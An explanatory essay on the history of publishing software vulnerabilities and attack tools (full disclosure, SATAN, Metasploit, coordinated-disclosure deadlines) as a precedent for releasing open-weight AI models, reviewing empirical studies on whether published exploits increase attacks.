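# Public release of offensive security tools as a precedent for openly available AI capabilities

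## What is being compared: public attack tools and open AI models?

Offensive security tools are programs that attack computer systems. Professional testers use them to find weaknesses before criminals do, and criminals use many of the same ones. For more than thirty years, security researchers have published these tools for anyone to use, along with the software flaws they exploit. Many of these researchers believe this openness has made defenders stronger. Many companies and some scholars now make a similar argument for open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

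Security researchers and AI developers can both choose how much to release. A researcher can publish a warning or a working attack tool, and a developer can publish a paper or the model itself.

### The life of a vulnerability

Heron is an invented mail server, the software an organisation runs to receive and deliver its email. Its code contains a mistake in the part that reads the recipient's address. If the address contains certain characters, the server runs the rest of the line as a command, so a stranger who sends one such email can install programs on the machine or read everybody's mail. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, such as the stranger's email.

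A researcher discovers the flaw, perhaps by reading the code or by using a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. At this point the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that the software's maker does not know about it or has not yet patched it. Someone else may also have found it independently. Security specialists call this rediscovery, and how often it happens affects whether keeping a flaw secret protects anyone.

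The researcher can now choose full disclosure, publishing the details to everyone at once whether or not a patch exists, or coordinated disclosure, telling Heron's maker first and publishing after a patch or a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated such cases since 1988 and describes the practice in its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Researchers, makers and coordinators share the work of the first five, but only the people who operate the affected machines are responsible for deployment, which means installing the fix.

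Heron's maker confirms the report, writes a patch (a software change that removes the vulnerability) and releases it with a public advisory, which typically names the affected versions, the severity and the remedy. One advisory from May 2026 concerned Exim, a real and widely used mail server. Federico Kirschbaum of XBOW, an automated security-testing company, had reported a memory error in it on 1 May. According to The Hacker News' *New Exim BDAT Vulnerability Exposes GnuTLS Builds to Potential Code Execution* (2026), the flaw affected versions 4.97 to 4.99.2 built with one particular encryption library, and upgrading to 4.99.3 was the only remedy. Attackers also read advisories to learn which part of the program to examine, and they can compare the patched code with the old code to find the mistake.

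Soon afterwards the researcher publishes a proof of concept, a minimal exploit that shows the vulnerability is real. For Heron this might be a twenty-line script that makes the server create a harmless empty file. A volunteer then rewrites the script as a module for an exploit framework, an offensive security tool that collects many exploits behind one interface. The best-known framework is Metasploit, whose maker, Rapid7, regularly announces new modules. *Metasploit Wrap-Up 01/30/2026* (2026) lists seven, three of them aimed at the telephone software FreePBX. Each of these three uses several vulnerabilities in sequence, the first to get past the login and a later one to run code on the machine. Someone who uses one of these modules doesn't need to understand how the vulnerabilities fit together. Both criminals and red teams (people hired to attack an organisation to test its defences) can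 run one in minutes.

Meanwhile, some of Heron's users have not installed the patch and are still exposed. The real case of the SmarterMail mail server shows how fast attackers can move and how long exposure can last. The security company watchTowr reported a flaw in SmarterMail to its maker on 8 January 2026, and the maker released a patch a week later. The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw within two days of the patch. watchTowr also published a proof of concept that needed only an administrator's username. The internet-scanning group Shadowserver still found more than 6,000 vulnerable servers online, according to ThaiCERT's *Shadowserver Detects Over 6,000 Internet-Exposed SmarterMail Servers Vulnerable to a Critical Flaw*. These facts alone do not establish whether the attackers learned the method from the proof of concept or from the patch.

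An older Exim flaw is the most similar to Heron's. It let anyone who sent a specially written email run commands with full control of the server. Exim released the fix in June 2019. *NSA Releases Advisory on Sandworm Actors Exploiting an Exim Vulnerability* (2020), a notice from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reports that Sandworm, a Russian state hacking group, had been attacking unpatched servers since at least August 2019. TechTarget reported that hundreds of thousands of servers still ran vulnerable versions a year after disclosure.

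### Four acts of publication

Heron's story contains three separate acts of publication, and possibly an earlier fourth, because the researcher may have found the flaw with a public fuzzer. The four differ in how much work they leave to an attacker and in how well a single patch counters them, but arguments about openness often treat them as the same.

| What someone publishes | Example | Work left for an attacker | Effect of one patch |
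|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw | The advisory on Heron's address handling | Work out how to trigger the flaw, then write the exploit | Closes the flaw wherever users install it |
| An exploit | The script that sends the email | Adapt it to a target and to a purpose | Defeats the exploit wherever users install it |
| A tool that packages many exploits | Metasploit | Choose a module and a target | Defeats one module and leaves the others |
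| A general capability that can produce new exploits | A fuzzer, or an AI model that finds flaws and writes code | Depends on how much of the job the capability covers | Removes one result and leaves the capability |

These categories overlap in places. A framework also contains general parts, such as code for controlling a machine after a break-in, and a detailed advisory may effectively be instructions for an attack. A fuzzer usually only finds a crash, and a person with some skill has to turn that into something that gives an attacker control.

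General capabilities were publicly available before AI models existed. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, note that fuzzers and related programs have long been free to download, although they find flaws on a scale no human can match. Eireann Leverett, in Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools*, gives an older example, the compiler, which turns human-readable code into something a machine can run. All compiled malware has passed through a compiler, and operating systems include compilers for free. Leverett considers it hair-splitting to separate the tools that built the internet from the tools people use for hacking, and so defends exploits, hacking tools and compilers in a single argument. This position is reasoned, but it means that evidence about one of them can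 be used to support all of them.

AI models belong in the last row of the table to the extent that they can do this work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, cites recent research in which AI agents identified software vulnerabilities, including zero-days. Unlike a fuzzer, such a model can also draft letters and summarise contracts.

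### How developers release AI models

Suppose a company trains a model that can find flaws like Heron's and write the email that exploits them. The company must decide how much access to give others. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) puts the options in an order that later writers still use: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API access, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman groups papers and training code separately, as components that help others replicate a model.

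A research paper describes how the company trained the model and how well it performed. Like a security advisory, it shares knowledge but leaves most of the work to the reader, who would still need the data, chips and money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Publishing the training code as well saves a competent team some effort, but the team still has to pay for the training run.

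With paid access, the company keeps the model on its own servers. Customers use it through an application or connect their own programs to it through an API, an interface between programs. Some providers also let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. Because every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can enforce rules, watch for abuse and withdraw access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the researcher Toby Shevlane with introducing the term structured access for this arrangement. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned and reported the accounts of customers working in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Heron's story has no equivalent to this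 control, because a person who has downloaded Metasploit runs it without sending anything through Rapid7.

Gated access makes a capability available only to users whom the provider has checked. Solaiman says a developer can add gating to any of the technical arrangements, hosted or downloadable, but judges it much weaker for downloads, since one approved user can pass the file to others. Weights are also hard to hold back. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted version in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Staged release instead spreads availability over time. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms between the stages.

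The last step is to let anyone download the weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. A large model has billions of weights, and anyone with a copy of them has the working model.

These steps do not correspond exactly to the four acts of publication in security. The acts differ in how much of the attack is already built, while the AI steps differ in what the developer releases and to whom. Publishing weights is closest to publishing a general capability outright, and paid access to such a model is more like renting out that capability under supervision.

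### Open weights and open source

People often call downloadable models "open source", but what is true of open-source software is only partly true of them. Open-source software comes with its source code, the text that programmers write, under a licence that lets others use, change and redistribute it with few conditions. A stranger can read the code of an open-source mail server, find the line with the mistake and correct it, but a model's weights are a file of numbers with no such line to find.

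Most developers who release weights keep back the training data and training code, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models. Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argued that training data is a neural network's source code, because the data programs it, and that most models labelled "open source" therefore do not deserve the label. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, allows developers to withhold some data so that open models can also exist in fields where nobody can lawfully share the data. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, call the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, since the benefits and risks depend on which components a developer releases. Some models are fully open, such as GPT-J, which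 the research collective EleutherAI released together with its training dataset.

Open weights let people use and alter a model without the developer's knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but anyone who saved the file keeps it. Users can also strip out the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. One method is called abliteration, and CBS News found more than 8,000 entries under "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Metasploit runs on an ordinary laptop, but Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes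 substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

Open models also trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), or by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### The claim and the choice

The claim linking the two subjects is that publishing attack methods and tools left defenders stronger, and that publishing the weights of capable AI models will do the same. Whether this is true affects the choice between nonproliferation, which limits harm by restricting who can obtain a capability, and resilience, which limits harm by preparing society to withstand and recover from misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, and object that nonproliferation "relies on a single chokepoint".

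The offence-defence balance, a term often used in this debate, is the question of whether a given capability or piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote in a July 2026 letter that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

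Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. By that measure, an exploit for a flaw that every Heron user has already patched adds almost no risk, and a new open model adds risk only through what it can do that earlier models and tools could not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out a weakness of this measure, which is that a long series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

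## Why did security researchers start publishing attack methods?

Security researchers began publishing attack methods in protest against private reporting. In the early years of computer networks, someone who found a flaw in a program usually told only its maker. After 1988 they could also tell CERT/CC, then called CERT, which checked the report, alerted the maker and announced the problem once a fix existed. According to *Full Disclosure* (Schneier, 2001), makers faced no penalty for doing nothing because CERT kept quiet until there was a fix, so many flaws went unfixed for years. Some makers also threatened researchers who wanted to go public.

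The arrangement was hard on the administrators who ran the affected machines. Perry Metzger (1994), in *Re: FIRST and CERT*, described telephoning CERT during a scare over Sendmail, a widely used mail program. He was responsible for systems at a large brokerage and had to decide whether to stop work that depended on the internet. He asked whether attackers could reach a machine that had no direct connection to them, and whether removing one component would stop the attack. The staff would not tell him, and they had no procedure for him to prove he was trustworthy. He eventually got the information from friends and from contacts at Sun, which made his system.

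### Bugtraq and its arguments

Metzger posted his complaint to Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin had started in November 1993. Under its charter, members were to discuss Unix security holes in detail, including how to exploit and fix them. Exploits had circulated before on the older CORE and Zardoz lists, but anyone could read Bugtraq, as John Hawkinson (1994) pointed out in *Re: If Orson Welles were only alive...*. By October 1994 it had about 2,000 members, according to Chasin's *FROM THE MODERATOR* (1994).

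Many researchers wanted attack methods published because publication put pressure on vendors. David Miller (1994), in *Re: Security through obscurity, etc.*, preferred the hacker group 8lgm to CERT because 8lgm might actually publish soon, and vendors reacted to that threat. Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, asked for verifiable evidence that disclosure brought good patches sooner. People at computer companies had told him that disclosure sometimes made them release fixes with less testing.

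der Mouse (1994), in *full disclosure*, replied to Spafford without offering such evidence, and argued that the speed of makers was almost beside the point. One of der Mouse's machines ran NetBSD, a system that its users maintain themselves, and the other ran an old release with no money for an upgrade. No company was going to send patches for either, so without published details der Mouse could not even tell whether they were vulnerable. This argument holds however makers behave, but it helps only people who can write or adapt a fix. Spafford (1994), in *Re: FIRST and CERT*, estimated that a large number of administrators had less than a year's experience with Unix.

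Supporters of disclosure also said that secrecy protected nobody because attackers already knew about the flaws. An article in the magazine of the computing association USENIX (1999) argued that if one person finds a flaw, someone else has probably found it already or will. Paul Vixie (1994), in *Re: Pro Disclosure*, accepted much of this argument but still defended CERT. He described a typical case in which attackers used a hole before any defender noticed it. CERT's announcement then alerted attackers who had not yet heard of it, and administrators worked out the details last. Vixie wanted administrators to learn sooner but saw no way to inform them without also informing the remaining attackers.

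Even on Bugtraq, few people asked for everything to be published at once. Pete Hartman (1994), in *disclosure list announcement*, counted 25 replies to an informal survey. Seven favoured full disclosure after a delay or in stages, three favoured it without conditions, three would have held back trivial exploits, and two opposed full disclosure. The sample was small and self-selected, but the most popular option, delayed or staged disclosure, was close to what the profession later adopted.

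### SATAN and Back Orifice

In 1995 the argument shifted from messages to programs. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema had written SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, which could remotely examine any computer on the internet. It probed the network services a machine offered and listed the weaknesses it found, with an explanation and a remedy for each. The Independent reported at the time that every flaw SATAN looked for was already public, but in practice only dedicated administrators had known where to look, and SATAN made that knowledge easier to use.

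SATAN's developers released it in stages, as OpenAI later did with GPT-2. According to the schedule in Sun Managers' *Summary: Satan-where to find it*, selected expert sites got a copy on 24 February and selected major sites got one on 15 March, when the documentation also became public. Everyone could download the program on 5 April. CERT examined the test version and published an advisory, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), two days before the public release. Administrators therefore had some warning, which they often don't get with Metasploit modules and exploit scripts.

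Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, dismissed him when he announced the plan to release SATAN, according to The Independent, and the Oakland Tribune compared the release to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses. In 1998, the technical publisher O'Reilly published *Protecting Networks with SATAN*, which promoted the program as an aid to administrators. Schneier noted in 2001 that vulnerability scanners had become ordinary commercial products.

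Back Orifice was harder to defend as a diagnostic tool. The Cult of the Dead Cow, a publicity-seeking hacker group, released it at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 1998, with a name that mocked Microsoft's BackOffice products. Once installed on a Windows 95 or 98 computer, often by trickery, it let a remote user read files, record keystrokes and run programs. Microsoft responded that it exploited no flaw in Windows. The group argued that Windows gave any installed program this much freedom. A 1999 version also ran on Windows NT, included its source code, and was described by the group as a network administration tool. Schneier thought commercial remote-administration products were much like Back Orifice but had fewer features.

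Patches could close many of the holes that SATAN reported, but Back Orifice used Windows largely as Microsoft had designed it, so Microsoft had no single mistake to correct.

### "Information anarchy"

In October 2001, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, made the best-known case against full disclosure in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. Culp (2001) had evidence that the critics of 1994 lacked. Five worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, had attacked networks in the previous year: Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. Each used a vulnerability for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and some of the worms' writers had copied the published exploit code and even its file names.

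Culp disputed the benefits that supporters claimed for publication. He argued that administrators did not need exploit details to protect themselves, just as people with headaches do not need to know the cause before taking an aspirin. He also argued that publication did not frighten users into patching, since few had installed fixes that were available up to a year before some of the worms. In response to the claim that publication put pressure on makers, he warned that if openness about flaws always led to attacks, makers would "find other ways to protect their customers". He asked researchers to tell the maker, wait for the patch, and then publish what users needed without instructions for an attack. He thought it better not to build a diagnostic tool that could not be restricted to legitimate administrators.

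The copied code shows that worm writers used what researchers had published, but not how many worms would have appeared anyway. Culp conceded that skilled people would still write them. Users' failure to install available fixes also complicates his case. If most users did not patch, withholding exploit details after the patch would have given them more time only until somebody worked the details out again.

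Large companies and security vendors welcomed the essay and nearly everyone else panned it, according to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001). In the most detailed reply, Schneier imagined a graph of the danger from one vulnerability over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the vulnerability, jumps when someone writes an automatic exploit, and falls after a patch, though never to zero. He called the area under the curve the window of exposure. Secrecy is meant to shrink the window by keeping the curve low, and disclosure by getting a patch released sooner.

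Schneier thought disclosure had worked, because companies that had once ignored reports of flaws now hurried to fix them. He wrote that companies dismissed vague reports as unreal and detailed reports without code as theoretical, so only working code convinced them, and that outsiders could use the same code to check that a patch worked. He was well placed to judge, but he gave no count of patches before and after the Bugtraq mailing list began.

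Schneier agreed with Culp on one point, calling it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits, because a tool gives an attack to people who could never have devised it. But he admitted that the line was blurred, citing SATAN and Back Orifice, and said that when in doubt he would rather get the information to the people who needed it.

### Deadlines as a compromise

Rules already existed for much of what Culp wanted. *Microsoft's Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure, The New Non-Issue* reminded him of RFPolicy, which a researcher calling himself Rain Forest Puppy had published in June 2000. He wrote it partly because software makers kept complaining that nobody had given them a chance. The second version gave a maker five working days to respond to a report. The researcher would wait longer if the maker stayed in contact and had good reasons for delay, but could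 publish if the maker fell silent.

From 9 October 2000, CERT's policy was to publish every reported vulnerability after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks (CERT/CC, 2000). It still withheld exploits because, in its experience, they harmed more people than they helped, as Government Technology reported. Some readers thought even the Bugtraq list had become too cautious, and in July 2002 a group of them started an unmoderated rival called Full-Disclosure.

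These rules became coordinated disclosure, in which the deadline preserves the threat of publication that Miller had valued in 8lgm. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, set the best-known deadline, 90 days, when it started in 2014. If the maker has not fixed the flaw by then, the team publishes the details. Since 2021, if the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team has normally waited another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the patch.

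In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of earlier notice. About a week after reporting a flaw, it now publishes the maker, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but withholds the technical details. The trial addresses a delay that the deadline does not cover. A company may fix a component promptly while other companies that build it into their own products take months to pass the fix on. With early notice, those companies know that a flaw has been reported, but attackers also learn which product to examine.

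### From publishing flaws to publishing tools

A deadline makes sense when one maker can repair one flaw, but attack tools fit this pattern less and less. Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003, separated two jobs that earlier exploit writers had often combined. The exploit breaks into the machine, and a second piece of code, the payload, then does whatever the user wants. Because the parts are interchangeable, anyone who contributes a new exploit can use payloads that others have already written.

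Many of its successors focus on what happens after a break-in. Mimikatz, which Benjamin Delpy first released in 2011, extracts passwords and other login secrets from the memory of Windows computers. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product from 2012, lets a red team control compromised machines as a patient intruder would. PowerShell Empire, from 2015, does similar work through PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows. Software makers can make these techniques harder to use, as Microsoft has done with Mimikatz, but there is seldom a single vulnerability to report and a set date to publish it.

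Researchers also had private reasons to publish. Matt Goerzen and Gabriella Coleman interviewed dozens of people for *Wearing Many Hats*, a history of the 1990s hacking scene. They found that hackers became respectable employees partly by publishing flaws openly and partly through publicity stunts and work with journalists. Shepherd (2003) wrote in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that public recognition advertised the skills and services of whoever announced a flaw. Schneier complained of companies that published flaws to sell their own products, though he added that a selfish motive does not make the information bad. Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009 and sells a paid edition beside the free one.

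Openness also helped people without contacts enter the field. In January 2021, the consultancy Accenture, which owned the Bugtraq mailing list, announced that it would close the list, then reversed the decision two days later. In *On Second Thought* (2021), Accenture Security said that many of its staff had started in the industry by reading Bugtraq.

Commercial interest can also favour secrecy. A red team's private tool keeps working longer than a public one, because defenders have not learned to recognise it. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a reply to the critic Andrew Thompson, describes most red teams as keeping their tools private and publishing late, if at all.

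### The 2019 dispute over offensive security tools

Thompson worked for the security company FireEye, whose Mandiant division investigates break-ins. In 2019 he argued that the unrestricted release of offensive security tools did more harm than good and had "no viable justification". He agreed with his opponents that testing systems by attacking them helps security and that tools help the testers. Miessler's *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control* quotes these opening premises. Thompson objected only to putting the tools on the internet for everyone.

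Thompson then divided a threat into motive, opportunity and capability. He argued that a newly found vulnerability gives an intruder an opportunity, and that anyone who automates its use supplies a capability. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* rejects this division. It argues that understanding a flaw is already a capability, which write-ups and tools make easier to use, and that the opportunity is the insecure machine, which its owner can protect. If Thompson was right, whoever writes a tool adds a harm that a written advisory does not. If his critics were right, tools and advisories differ only in degree, and supporters of a rule against tools would have to explain why it spares detailed advisories.

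Thompson also had good evidence for his claim that real intruders use the public tools. *Adding to the Dialogue*, daniel-infosec's defence of Thompson's position, cites his finding that APT33, a hacking group linked to Iran, used Empire, Metasploit and Mimikatz. Some opponents answered that they had never seen this, which is weak evidence against the records of a company that investigates break-ins. However, showing that intruders use the tools does not establish how much damage the tools added.

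His critics therefore put more weight on the argument that, without Empire, intruders would write their own tools, which defenders would never have seen, whereas defenders can at least study a public tool and learn to detect it. daniel-infosec considered this the best objection and gave two answers. Intruders have limited money and time, so building tools leaves them less of both for attacks. And studying a public tool helps only organisations that can quickly write or install new detection rules, whereas most companies, in daniel-infosec's experience, can barely manage basic security. The post proposed surveying organisations of different sizes to find out how many could respond to a new tool. That would have tested the central disagreement better than the anecdotes both sides were exchanging.

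Thompson's opponents also doubted that restriction could work or would be fair. They pointed out that there were illegal copies of Cobalt Strike even though its maker checked buyers, and that attack tools had been stolen from the US National Security Agency. They expected the weakest organisations to lose access first. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (scriptjunkie, 2019) records another objection to voluntary restraint: most people who release tools already believe in sharing them and would carry on. daniel-infosec accepted that restriction meant gatekeeping but defended it by comparing it to medicine, where anyone can buy some drugs but others need a doctor's prescription.

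The argument ended without a settlement. By January 2020, Caudill (2020), in *Utilitarian Nightmare*, could write that the storm on Twitter had largely passed.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft issued emergency patches for Exchange, its mail server, because attackers were already breaking in through several previously unknown flaws. On 10 March the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, which Microsoft owns. GitHub removed it within hours, explaining that the code concerned a recently disclosed vulnerability that attackers were exploiting. Critics replied that the patch was already out, that GitHub hosted many similar exploits for other companies' products, and that Microsoft appeared to be protecting its own product. Others defended the removal because tens of thousands of Exchange servers were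 still unpatched.

GitHub published a draft policy in April 2021, asked researchers for comments and adopted a revised version in June. The policy explicitly allows vulnerability research, exploits, malware samples and tools with both good and bad uses. It forbids using GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm. In rare cases of widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict a particular file to disrupt an ongoing attack that uses the site to deliver the malicious code. It would normally require visitors to log in to see the file, and would remove it only as a last resort. The owner can appeal.

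Culp and Schneier both wanted to judge a publication by how much it helped an unskilled attacker. GitHub's test is whether someone is using the site to deliver an attack. Under a strict reading of that test, Jang's code would probably have stayed up, because the intruders had been breaking into Exchange servers before he posted it.

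## What do attackers gain from a public exploit or tool?

Culp's evidence from the worms of 2001 didn't show how many attacks would have happened without published exploits. Researchers have since counted attacks before and after disclosure, compared flaws that have public exploits with flaws that don't, and looked for public tools inside criminal and state malware. Attackers clearly use what researchers publish. The harm that publication adds is harder to measure, because nobody can observe the same flaw both with and without a published exploit.

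### Attacks before and after disclosure

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used data from 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users. They picked 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public database and searched the honeypots' traffic for known attack patterns, in nine weekly samples between November 2002 and December 2003. To account for general changes in the level of attacks, they compared the change in attacks on newly published flaws with the change over the same period for flaws that were still secret.

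By this comparison, publishing a flaw added about 0.74 attacks per machine per day, and releasing a patch for an already published flaw removed about 0.48. Publishing a flaw and its patch together added about 0.25. A regression that controlled for time, location and the particular flaw gave a smaller rise from publication, about 0.11 attacks a day, but it also showed 0.17 more attacks a day after a patch than before it. The researchers explained that a patch shows attackers where the mistake is, and attackers expect many users to be slow to install it. When the researchers also controlled for how long each flaw had been public, patches again reduced attacks. Publication was associated with more attacks under every method, while the effect of patches depended on the model.

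The sample was small, since only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. Honeypots also miss intruders who choose specific targets, and they count attempts, so a failed attack on a patched machine counts as much as a successful one.

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied far more machines. Their employer, Symantec, kept a log of the program files, harmless or not, that appeared on 11 million customers' computers. They took files that Symantec had since identified as attacks on particular flaws and searched the log for earlier copies. If a copy predated the flaw's disclosure, attackers had been using the flaw as a zero-day. They found 18 such flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Attacks on 15 of the 18 had reached fewer than 1,000 machines each.

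After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Some of that increase may come from a change in how the researchers counted attacks. Before disclosure they counted downloads in the log, and afterwards they counted detections by Symantec's antivirus software, which recognises an attack much more easily once the company knows what to look for. The log also covered only program files, so attacks hidden in PDF or Word documents left little trace in the earlier period. The sample contains only flaws that attackers had already found useful, so it cannot show how disclosure affects an ordinary flaw.

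Still, some of the rise is probably real. The number of distinct malicious files per day also increased, by a factor of at least 183, and Bilge and Dumitras doubted that attackers repackaging the same exploit could account for all of that increase. They thought it more likely that other malware writers had adopted exploits already proven in use. For four of the flaws, they could also find when an exploit was published, which was within a day of disclosure in each case. Attackers had working exploits for those flaws 8 to 30 months earlier. The published code therefore did not help the people who began these attacks, though it may have greatly helped those who joined later.

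Attackers also react to disclosures they expect. In 2011, intruders attacked the security company RSA with a file that exploited a flaw not yet public. They sent that file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw was disclosed. Bilge and Dumitras suggest that they were trying to use it as much as possible before the flaw was patched. If that is common, some attacks around a disclosure date come from people who already had the exploit and were hurrying to use it.

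Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, studied whether the way a flaw is disclosed affects attacks, which is closer to the question Bugtraq's members had argued over. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a Temple University class summary of the paper. Attacks began sooner and reached more of the firms after full disclosure than after limited, or coordinated, disclosure. The effect was larger when many flaws were being disclosed at once. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner.

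The researchers interpret the earlier end of attacks as a sign that full disclosure also speeds up defence, since attackers give up on a flaw when attacks on it stop working. In their article for LSE Business Review, they warn against concluding that limited disclosure is better. Their result is the best evidence from this period for a trade-off, but an equal number of attacks does not mean equal harm, because an attack in the first week reaches more unpatched machines than one a year later. The researchers also note that weaker and poorer groups may suffer more of the harm. The people who found these flaws chose how to disclose them, so the fully disclosed flaws may have differed from the others in ways that also affected attacks.

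### Does published code make a flaw more likely to be used?

These studies mostly track when a flaw becomes public, rather than when someone releases a working exploit or a framework module. If Culp and Schneier were right about easy-to-use exploits, attackers should use a larger share of the flaws that have published code than of those that don't.

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) studied 25,159 vulnerabilities published between June 2016 and June 2018. It recorded whether each had a proof of concept in Exploit-DB, a public archive, and whether any of three exploit frameworks, including Metasploit, had a module for it. Evidence of real attacks from four security data providers showed that attackers used 921 of the vulnerabilities, or 3.7%, in the first twelve months. The share was 16.5% among the 2,212 with a published proof of concept and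 37.1% among the 283 with a framework module. These figures imply a rate of about 2.4% for vulnerabilities with no published proof of concept, so those with one were about seven times as likely to be used.

Attackers prefer widely used products, and researchers write more exploits for them too, so the comparison needs to allow for the product. Jacobs and colleagues did this with a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the odds of an event:

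ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that attackers use the flaw within a year, each x is a feature such as "a proof of concept exists" or "the maker is Microsoft", and each β is the weight of that feature. A feature with weight β multiplies the odds by e^β. The weight was 1.50 for a published proof of concept, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5, 2.00 for a framework module (about 7.4), and 2.44 for a Microsoft product (about 11.5).

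The model's estimates depend heavily on the target. For a flaw that lets attackers run code and has three references in its public record, the estimated chance of use within a year is about 1.5% without a published proof of concept and about 6% with one, if the product's maker is not one of the seven companies in the model. If Microsoft makes the product, the chances are about 15% and 43%. These are correlations, and would measure the effect of publishing only if the model's features captured everything else that makes a flaw attractive to attackers.

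*Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020), a later and larger study by some of the same researchers, covered about 76,000 vulnerabilities from 2009 to 2018 and drew on sensors in more than 100,000 corporate networks. Attackers had exploited about 5.5% of the vulnerabilities. The researchers compared collections of published exploits by how many of the vulnerabilities in each collection attackers had exploited, and by the share of all exploited vulnerabilities that each collection contained.

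| Collection | Flaws covered | Share of them that attackers used | Share of all attacked flaws that it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit-DB (scripts and source code) | 9,055 | 17.9% | 38.8% |
| Elliot (framework) | 285 | 34.4% | 2.3% |
| Metasploit (framework) | 1,208 | 63.2% | 18.2% |

Someone using Exploit-DB often has to edit a script or compile source code, while Metasploit's modules work through an interface. Attackers exploited a much larger share of the flaws covered by Metasploit than of those in Exploit-DB, as one would expect if convenience drives attacks. But only about half of all the flaws attackers exploited had published code in the researchers' sources, so attackers often managed without it or found it somewhere the researchers did not look.

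Companies that sell advice on patching have publicised similar numbers. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction*, written with the data firm Cyentia, reported that 23% of flaws had exploit code and that attackers were seen to use 2%. TechBeacon's *Data science takes on exploits* reported from the same work that published code made attackers seven times more likely to use a flaw. Kenna sold software for deciding which flaws to patch first, so the finding that very few flaws matter was also an argument for buying it. Kenna supplied data for both academic papers and Cyentia's Jay Jacobs led them, so they are not an independent check. The base rates also vary with the data. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports public exploit code for only about 2 to 5% of flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, depending on the group of software makers. It calls public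 exploit code and real attacks "only loosely linked".

### Why the correlation is hard to interpret

Jacobs and colleagues acknowledged the main difficulty, which was that they could not tell whether Metasploit's contributors were good at picking flaws that attackers would use anyway, or whether attackers used those flaws because the modules existed. Contributors have good reason to pick such flaws, because red teams want exploits for the software their clients run, and criminals want exploits for the same software. Contributors also write modules for flaws already under attack, so a record that a module exists does not show whether the module or the attack came first.

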